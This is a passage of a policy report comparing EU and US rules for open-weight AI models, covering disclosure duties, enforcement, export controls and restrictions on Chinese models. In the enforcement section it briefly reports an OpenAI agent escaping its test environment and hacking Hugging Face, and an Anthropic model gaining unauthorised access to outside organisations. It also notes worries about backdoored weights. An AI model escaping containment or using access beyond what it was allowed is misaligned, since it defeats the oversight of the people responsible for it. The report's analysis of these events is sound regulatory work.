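A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model poses a systemic risk, the modified one is treated the same way, and the company must meet all the safety duties. This could affect the American developers that have built models with more than 100 billion parameters from Chinese ones, if they train them heavily and offer them in Europe.

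The one-third rule works well for ordinary business uses but badly for safety. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with far less than a third of its training compute, and the change in risk may be large. The Commission could in theory still treat that person as a provider, since the rule is only indicative, but an anonymous user who uploads an altered model is unlikely to notify the Commission. The guidelines justify the rule on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of small ones, including attempts to remove the model's safeguards.

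### Safety duties after the weights are public

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission expects providers to keep assessing and reducing risks for as long as people use the model. A developer that keeps its weights private can do this by watching for misuse, blocking accounts and changing the model. Once a developer has published its weights, it can do none of this for copies on other people's computers.

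An open-weight developer can still meet some duties before release, by testing the model as thoroughly as a closed one and protecting the weights from theft. Reporting incidents is harder because it depends on what hosts and users pass on. Reducing risks is hardest because a corrected version helps only the people who choose to install it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals with part of this problem. Independent experts drafted the Code, and providers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, the appropriate safeguards depend partly on a model's release strategy, and they should withstand attempts to get around them, including by fine-tuning. A signatory must protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, so publishing them does not breach the security commitment. A model that is less capable than one already available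 for download does not need this protection.

The Code suggests some monitoring methods that work without control over the model, such as taking reports from users, paying people who find flaws, and looking for signs of misuse in public code repositories and forums. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines another commitment, which doesn't depend on whether a company publishes its weights. Companies must make particular people responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and independently checking risks, and must give them enough money, staff and computing power.

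Under the Code, an open-weight developer still has few options if it discovers a serious danger after release. It could take down the official files, publish a safer version and ask hosts to switch. This would help, because most users of the very largest models rely on hosts. But it would not reach people who run the model privately, who may include those who most want to misuse it.

The developer therefore has to settle almost every safety question before it publishes. If tests show that a model is acceptable only when somebody monitors how people use it, a closed developer could sell access to it under the Code, but an open-weight developer probably could not release it. Supporters of open models can fairly complain that the same rules restrict them more, but this is because nobody can recall published weights, and a regulator that ignored that would be treating unlike cases alike. Their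 stronger complaint is that the Act and the guidelines do not explain what a reasonable publisher should do after release, so it is hard for a developer to know when it has done enough.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused in July 2025, and no Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories that August. A provider that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It can also expect more questions and requests for model access from the Commission.

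### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law delayed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months, according to an independent guide also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It did not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models, the law firm Steptoe points out, so open-weight developers that had hoped for a delay did not get one.

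The Omnibus changed who supervises products built on these models. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models, now alone supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The AI Office therefore supervises DeepSeek's own chatbot. National authorities would normally still supervise a chatbot that a Spanish company builds on DeepSeek's weights, even if both products run the same model.

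The new law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and has no exemption for open-source systems. It covers systems intended to produce such material and those that foreseeably produce it because the provider did not include reasonable safeguards.

The law's treatment of open releases is more specific than anything in Article 55. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states in its introduction that safeguards should deal with foreseeable ways of getting around them "without significant technical modification". If people get around them, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for how it released the system, and the text mentions open-source releases as an example. An open-weight developer could be responsible for an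 image generator that produces banned material after a simple change to the prompt, but probably not for one that someone has retrained for the purpose. A similar distinction would make the duties on systemic-risk models much clearer, but it would leave people less protected against the kind of retraining that makes open weights risky.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, test their models, order them to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. Moonshot appears to be one of them, with annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June, so its maximum fine would be a larger share of revenue than Alibaba's.

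Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers in the EU, found the Commission very cooperative before August, but the requests showed that the AI Office now expected providers to have their documentation and representatives in place.

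In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recalling a closed model could mean the developer switching off access in Europe. For an open-weight model, the Commission could have the official files taken down and might persuade European hosts to stop offering it, but private copies would remain.

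The AI Office's best-known information requests so far concern closed models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, describes how, over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. An open-weight developer could answer the questions on security and evaluation in much the same way, but it would have little to say about monitoring.

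The Commission may not have a strong case even against the closed developers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which makes the Hugging Face incident hard to classify. In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for stronger AI regulation, but its account here relays press reports.

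Staffing limits how much the Commission can do. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the campaign group Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A team of 36 can send letters to dozens of companies, but it cannot test every large model that appears on Hugging Face. It will probably concentrate on a few important cases, which it has so far chosen in response to incidents.

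It is unclear how hard the Commission has pressed Chinese providers. The August requests went to more than 30 companies, which may well include Chinese ones, but only OpenAI and Anthropic appear by name in the incident reports. The Commission has an obvious reason to question DeepSeek about its poor data summary, because even exempt providers must publish a proper one.

虎嗅网 reports that none of China's main model developers had signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content by early August. About 190 organisations had, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. The code is separate from the General-Purpose AI Code, and refusing to sign it breaks no law. The same article wrongly claims that any model with at least 70 billion parameters counts as a systemic risk; DeepSeek-V3 is a counterexample. Chinese companies that believe this claim may overestimate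 what the Act requires of them.

The Commission would find it harder to enforce the Act against a company with little business in Europe. A developer whose model qualifies for the exemption does not need an EU representative, so the Commission may have no one in the EU to contact. It might also struggle to collect a fine. Alibaba is easier to reach because it sells cloud services to European customers. 虎嗅网 notes that Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba Cloud and built Qwen into its product management software. Alibaba could lose contracts if the Commission restricted its models, but European companies that rely on those models would also suffer.

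## American disclosure laws and open models

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act, and most of its disclosure duties for AI developers come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced models, which all three laws call frontier models. None of the laws exempts open-weight models or sets extra rules for them. Coverage depends on a developer's training compute and revenue, which leaves out most open-weight developers.

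### Which developers the state laws cover

California's law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

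Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is well below the compute threshold. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token have even more room. One with 100 billion active parameters would reach the threshold only after training on

10^26 / (6 × 100 × 10^9) ≈ 167 trillion tokens

which is eleven times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. A model can therefore have trillions of parameters, as Kimi K3 does, and still not be a frontier model in law.

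The heavier duties also depend on revenue. Moonshot's revenue appears to be below the $500 million threshold, so it would probably be exempt even if K3 crossed the compute threshold. Meta and Alibaba earn too much to qualify for this exemption. DeepSeek is harder to classify because the laws count affiliates' revenue, and DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund's group.

Under California's law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so posting weights on Hugging Face triggers the same duties as launching a paid service. The law mentions open source only in a passage on whom the state must consult when it reviews these definitions each year. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited comments until June 2026, and the department's first recommendations are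 due by 1 January 2027. According to the law's preamble, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may need legislation later. If California passed such legislation, many more open-weight developers would have to comply.

### What developers must publish and report

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer. Open-weight developers already include most of this in the description published with their model files, and the laws allow such a document to serve as the report.

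Large frontier developers must publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they look for these risks and decide whether to release a model.

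| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration by large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

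The content of a framework is largely up to the developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection states in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for lawmakers, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with a framework that describes its practices only in cursory terms.

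These duties suit open-weight developers better than the EU's safety rules do, because most of the duties end at release. The framework must cover the security of only "unreleased" weights, and no state requires a developer to monitor what people do with a model. The duty to report incidents continues after release, but California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that cannot see how people use its model will discover fewer. The states partly make up for this by letting any member of the public report an incident, which would include anyone who hosts the model.

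The definition of an incident also fits open weights badly. One kind of incident is unauthorised access to, or modification of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury. If a thief alters a closed model and someone is hurt as a result, the developer must report it. But an MIT licence authorises anyone to modify the model, so the developer of a model released under one probably has nothing to report when the same change hurts someone, unless the harm is catastrophic or the model was out of control.

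Another detail disadvantages open-weight developers. When they assess catastrophic risk, they may disregard information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model. A developer must therefore count a dangerous answer from its model even if DeepSeek's models already give the same one.

SB 53's penalties are modest and apply only to large developers. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer, whereas the EU can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover. Smaller frontier developers must publish their reports and disclose incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't.

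Illinois is the only state to require audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, as long as neither has a financial interest in the other and the fee does not depend on the findings. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding, because Illinois has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. An audit could still be useful for an open-weight model, because outsiders cannot tell from the weights whether the developer followed its own framework before release. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. It is unclear when those five years would begin for a model that anyone can still download from somebody else.

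### How the laws count modified copies

Fine-tuning adds to a model's compute in all three states. Suppose Meta trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and used another 2 × 10^25 on further training. The total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and Meta would be a frontier developer. If another company used the same 2 × 10^25 to train Meta's published weights further, the result might still be a frontier model, but it would have no frontier developer in California or New York, because those states' laws cover only a company that has itself used more than 10^26 FLOP on the model.

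The same wording protects businesses that adapt a model already above the threshold. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models. A bank can fine-tune such a model on its own records without filing anything. Someone who strips out the safeguards and uploads the altered model doesn't have to file anything either, and the original developer owes no release report on that copy because it did not deploy it. The original developer might still have to report a disaster the copy caused, depending on whether a court regarded the copy as one of "its" models.

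Illinois defines a frontier developer slightly differently, as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Those specifications count the computing power used for the original training run as well as for later changes. On a literal reading, a start-up that spent $100 fine-tuning an open frontier model would be a frontier developer. A court would probably prefer the narrower reading that matches the other two states' laws, but the drafters could have avoided the doubt by copying California's definition.

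The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains a minor ambiguity about hosts. It requires only large frontier developers to register, but the clause that sets the fine of up to $1,000 a day refers to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current registration. The act does not define "large frontier model". Illinois has the same clause. The most likely explanation is careless drafting, since a penalty must enforce a duty and hosts have no duty to register.

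None of the three laws counts the compute used to train a teacher model when a developer distils it. The EU leaves it out too, but the omission matters more in America because almost everything there depends on one very high threshold.

### Training data and content labels in California

A separate California law, AB 2013, covers far more open-weight models because it has no compute or revenue threshold. According to CalMatters' legislative digest *SB 53* (2025), developers must post documentation on the training data of any generative AI system or service released on or after 1 January 2022 and available to Californians. Developers who substantially modify a system must do the same. The law applies whether or not users pay.

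AB 2013's starting date is early enough to cover Llama 2, DeepSeek-R1 and almost every other open-weight model that people still use, while the EU has given older models until August 2027 to comply. The California law also covers many people who fine-tune a model and publish the result, though most of them have probably never heard of it and the state is unlikely to pursue them. Large developers face more risk because they must state whether their datasets contain copyrighted material, and authors have used that kind of admission to sue.

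California's content-labelling laws depend on developers controlling their systems after release, and open-weight developers have very little of that control. SB 942, from 2024, covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Their images, video and audio must carry a hidden mark showing that a machine made them. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company to keep the marking function. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled the function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date to 2 August 2026.

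A closed developer can comply by cutting off the customer's access, but an open-weight developer may not know who its licensees are, and revoking a licence doesn't delete the model from their computers. The developer may also be unable to revoke the licence. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Alibaba and Meta use for some of their models, describes its copyright grant as perpetual and irrevocable. A developer of a popular image model would need a different licence to be sure of complying, and that licence could disqualify it from the EU's open-source exemption.

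If a model like Kimi K3 produced images, the duty to revoke licenses would work better for it, because Moonshot signs contracts with the large companies that sell access to it. These companies are easy to find and have revenue to lose. Revocation does very little to stop an anonymous user who wants to pass off a fake video as real.

From 1 January 2027, AB 853 also bars download sites from knowingly offering the weights or source code of a generative system that fails to add the required marks. Hugging Face cannot inspect every model it holds, but because the ban covers only knowing violations, it mostly has to act on complaints. Removing a file there would deter most casual users. It would not affect ModelScope in China or privately shared copies, and users could still disable the marking in a compliant system. The state can realistically control only the default version, but that still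 has some value because most people never change the default.

### SB 1047 and the duty to shut models down

California's legislature had earlier tried to hold developers responsible for their models after release. SB 1047, which it passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely and promptly. The developer also had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor altered copies of it would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

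Open-weight developers objected that they could shut down their own servers but not other people's. Taken literally, a duty to shut down every copy would have banned developers from publishing the weights of models above the threshold. Legislators responded by limiting the duty to copies the developer controlled. This made it easy to meet, because a developer that had published its weights only had to be able to shut down its own servers.

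The rule on altered copies was the more serious problem. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* explains, a fine-tuned version counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, about nine times the compute DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. Almost every modification would have fallen below that threshold, leaving the original developer responsible for what other people did to its model. Supporters reasonably answered that removing safeguards is cheap and foreseeable, so a developer ought to consider it before publishing. But a developer that took this seriously might have found no safeguard good enough, and it would have been safest to keep the weights private.

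Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for a new approach, which became the basis for SB 53. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that SB 53 has neither the "kill switch" nor the third-party audits of earlier proposals. SB 53 also drops the responsibility for altered copies. According to the Assembly committee, legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

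New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act, as first passed, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of changes, and the amendments of March 2026 removed the ban on release and replaced the act's text with one modelled on California's. In all three states, a large developer that finds a serious danger in its tests may still publish the weights if its own framework allows this and it reports the results honestly.

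### Voluntary reviews and the draft federal law

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a scheme that lets developers show the government their strongest models before release. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer that takes part gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports that President Trump had declined to sign the May draft because he feared it would endanger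 America's lead over China.

The order rules out using the scheme as a basis for compulsory licensing of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. This helps open-weight developers because it covers publication. These developers would also benefit most from an early review, since they cannot recall a model after releasing it. Because the NSA tests ability instead of measuring compute, it could designate a small distilled model that no state law covers. But the scheme is voluntary, and the Chinese companies that publish most of the largest open-weight models have little reason to submit them to the NSA.

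The voluntary approach did not last long. According to Bullock, ten days after the order, the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He argues that the episode shows why Congress should replace improvised measures with a proper law.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws. The draft keeps their thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but even its lighter duties apply only to developers with revenue above $50 million. That would exempt a university or small research institute that trained a very large open model. Government-licensed auditors would have to audit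 large developers within a year of enactment and every six months after that. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

In return, the draft would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This would almost certainly include the three frontier laws. States could still enforce laws on distributing or using AI, so California could probably still regulate download sites. AB 2013 is a harder case, since it concerns training but applies only when a developer offers the system to the public. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but he thinks it would be harmful as written because it affects state law so broadly. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

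On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone version of the draft's rules on audits and transparency. Developers' duties would vary with their size, and the bill would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The state laws stand until Congress passes such a bill, although Davis Wright Tremaine warns that an earlier executive order directs federal agencies to challenge those they consider too burdensome.

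### European and American rules side by side

The table applies the rules to three models as if their developers were releasing them in January 2028, when the last of the Illinois duties take effect. It assumes that Muse Glimmer took less than 10^25 FLOP to train and that Claude Opus 5, whose training compute Anthropic does not disclose, took more than 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B falls between these two thresholds, so it is subject to the EU's strictest duties but to none of those in the American frontier laws.

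| Duty | Muse Glimmer (small, open) | Llama 3.1 405B (large, open) | Claude Opus 5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: copyright policy and training-data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU: technical documentation | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU: systemic-risk tests and incident reports | No | Yes | Yes |
| California: training-data documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three states: safety framework, release report and incident reports | No | No | Yes |
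| Illinois: annual audit | No | No | Yes |
| Federal government: review before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

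## Limits on publishing, exporting and using weights

Governments can restrict the publishing of weights, their transfer abroad, or the use of models from a particular country. These restrictions apply however much the developer has disclosed, whereas a disclosure duty lets a developer release its model once it has revealed certain facts.

| Restriction | Who has to obey | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
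| On publishing weights | Developers | Chinese scholars' proposal to keep the most sensitive models closed |
| On sending weights abroad | Anyone who holds them | China's draft export controls of October 2026 |
| On using models from a given country | Buyers and hosts | The US order to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies |

Publishing and exporting are hard to separate on the internet. People in almost any country can download a file from Hugging Face, so an export control with no exception for published files would in effect forbid publication. Restricting use is the main tool the United States has against a model that a Chinese company has already released, though such a restriction doesn't bind the developer.

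### American export law and published weights

American export rules cover technical information as well as goods, so an engineer who emails chip designs to a foreign company may need a licence. The rules exempt information that its owner has made public without limits on sharing it. Controlling who receives information is pointless once everyone can get it. The exemption also lets scientists publish papers without asking permission.

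The Biden administration kept this exemption when it wrote the first export control on weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains that the rule imposed a worldwide licensing requirement on the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. A developer might have needed a licence to send its weights privately to a customer in India, but not to publish them. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so the release of a stronger open-weight model would have exempted more closed models.

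The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang note that nothing has replaced it and that Chinese legal scholars have noticed this. Those scholars think uploading weights to Hugging Face still counts as publishing them under American law. Export rules do cover the chips used for training and, since 19 November, remote access to those chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

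In 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, advised the US government to monitor the risks of widely available weights and to keep the option of restricting some of them later.

### Whether weights are speech

An American law against publishing weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The closest precedents concern encryption software. In the 1990s people needed a government licence to post much of it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, and Peter Junger, a law professor, each sued. In 1999 an appeals panel decided that Bernstein's source code was speech and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restricted it before publication. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in the meantime. In 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment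 protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. People write source code for other people to read, whereas a training program sets the weights, and nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers as an argument. Developers could reply that researchers learn from studying weights, and that the First Amendment also protects instrumental music, which makes no argument either.

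A court might uphold restrictions on weights even if they are speech. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. A judge could reason the same way about a model that helps people break into computers. The government would still have to show that its rule served an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. That would be difficult if people could download an equally capable model from another country.

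A ban on Chinese models could infringe Americans' First Amendment right to receive foreign ideas, even though a company in China has no First Amendment rights of its own. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. In January 2025 the Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market, but it based that decision on the app's collection of Americans' data.

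The TikTok reasoning applies much better to DeepSeek's chat app than to its weights. As War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defence policy, points out, the apps send users' data to servers in China, while most users of Chinese open-weight models run them on computers they control. A government that refuses to buy Chinese models for its own offices avoids most of these constitutional questions, which may be one reason Washington has gone furthest in restricting government purchases.

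### Kimi K3 and the July dispute

American officials had drawn up restrictions on Chinese models well before Kimi K3. In 2025 a House committee suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying them, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes other plans from that year. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese labs to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations subject to special export limits, and circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who wanted less regulation stopped all of these plans.

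K3's launch on 16 July 2026 revived proposals for restrictions. By then some of the officials who had opposed them had left the White House. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the administration, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* reported that Senator Tom Cotton had written to the Commerce Secretary asking for a ban on Chinese AI for agencies and contractors. Cotton argued that Chinese weights might contain hidden backdoors and that audits offer limited assurance against them.

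The Trump administration targeted covert distillation rather than open weights. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation but condemned covert copying on an industrial scale, while officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for such copying. Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (24 July 2026) that it seemed certain some Chinese companies would end up on the Entity List.

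Adding a lab to the US Entity List seems unlikely to cut off American access to weights that are already public, though Axios says a listing would effectively cut off access to the lab's models. A listing requires a licence to send American goods, software or technology to the company, and downloading its weights doesn't send it any of these. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans can still download its GLM models.

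Treasury sanctions could do more, because they can bar payments. If sanctions made it illegal to sign the agreement that K3's licence requires of large hosts, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could not lawfully offer K3, even if the order never mentioned its weights. DeepSeek V4-Pro would be less exposed because its MIT licence requires no such agreement. These sanctions would do the most harm to Chinese developers that charge for open weights.

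### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. The copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose prohibition. They ask policymakers to fund computing power and shared datasets and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter does not mention China, although the models officials were proposing to restrict were Chinese.

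Many signatories had an obvious commercial interest in open-weight models. Fireworks AI, Together AI and Baseten make money by hosting them, and DoorDash uses Chinese ones. OpenAI's signature was more surprising, because two days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI may have been more willing to sign because the letter also calls for targeted legal measures against unlawful copying of closed models.

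Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the campaign. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, Huang defended open models in his first post on X, and Nvidia started an alliance for open security tools. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article on American policy towards Chinese models, quotes Huang telling Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". A ban on the cheapest good models could reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

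Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading American lab that did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position on its website on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also wrote that China's government could build a dangerous model in secret and never publish it.

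Amodei wants the government to keep advanced chips from China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* account, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That is compatible with Anthropic's denial, because a company can oppose a ban on open weights and still lobby for narrower limits.

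Mandatory testing could end up restricting publication. Amodei does not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. If the model would be safe only with monitoring, a regulator might have to forbid its release. Anthropic's position therefore rules out a ban on all open-weight models but allows bans on particular ones. It also depends on China's cooperation, as Amodei admits, because American tests cannot stop a release there. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making access to the American market conditional on passing such tests. For weights that are already public, this would in effect restrict their use.

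### From the August framework to the House report

In August the White House finished a framework for the voluntary reviews that Trump's June order had called for. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework lets companies submit closed models and does not restrict open models after release. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) criticises the apparent exclusion of both American and Chinese open-weight models. Under the framework, open-weight developers have no duty to submit their models and apparently cannot volunteer them.

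Congress took a similar approach in September, when it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Such efforts try to persuade businesses but don't restrict which models they can use.

Federal agencies have much less choice. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) describes an order that the Department of Homeland Security issued under a 2018 supply-chain security law. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. The order is dated 24 July, the same day as the industry letter, but the government did not publish it until 20 October. It excludes national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions.

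The order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". This wording appears broad enough to include an American company's software built on DeepSeek's downloaded weights, even if the software sends no data to China. The usual contract clause for such orders also bars contractors from using the excluded products in federal work.

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report that would extend this approach to other Chinese developers. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of its 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an American open-weight programme, systematic evaluation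 of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress or the agencies act on them.

The report compares Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that models are harder to trace than the equipment, because someone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

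The comparison is convincing on tracing but weaker on the difficulty of removal. The report estimates that replacing a model takes months, not years. Many customers switch faster, as Llama's rapid decline on OpenRouter in 2025 showed. A company that has fine-tuned a Chinese model on its own data would have more work, but it wouldn't have to replace equipment on cell towers.

The chairmen acknowledge in their findings that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. Meta released Muse Spark Open only five weeks before their report came out, so it is too early to know how many customers it will win. If it proves uncompetitive, many contractors affected by a ban would have to pay more for closed models, which would increase revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic.

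### China's draft export controls

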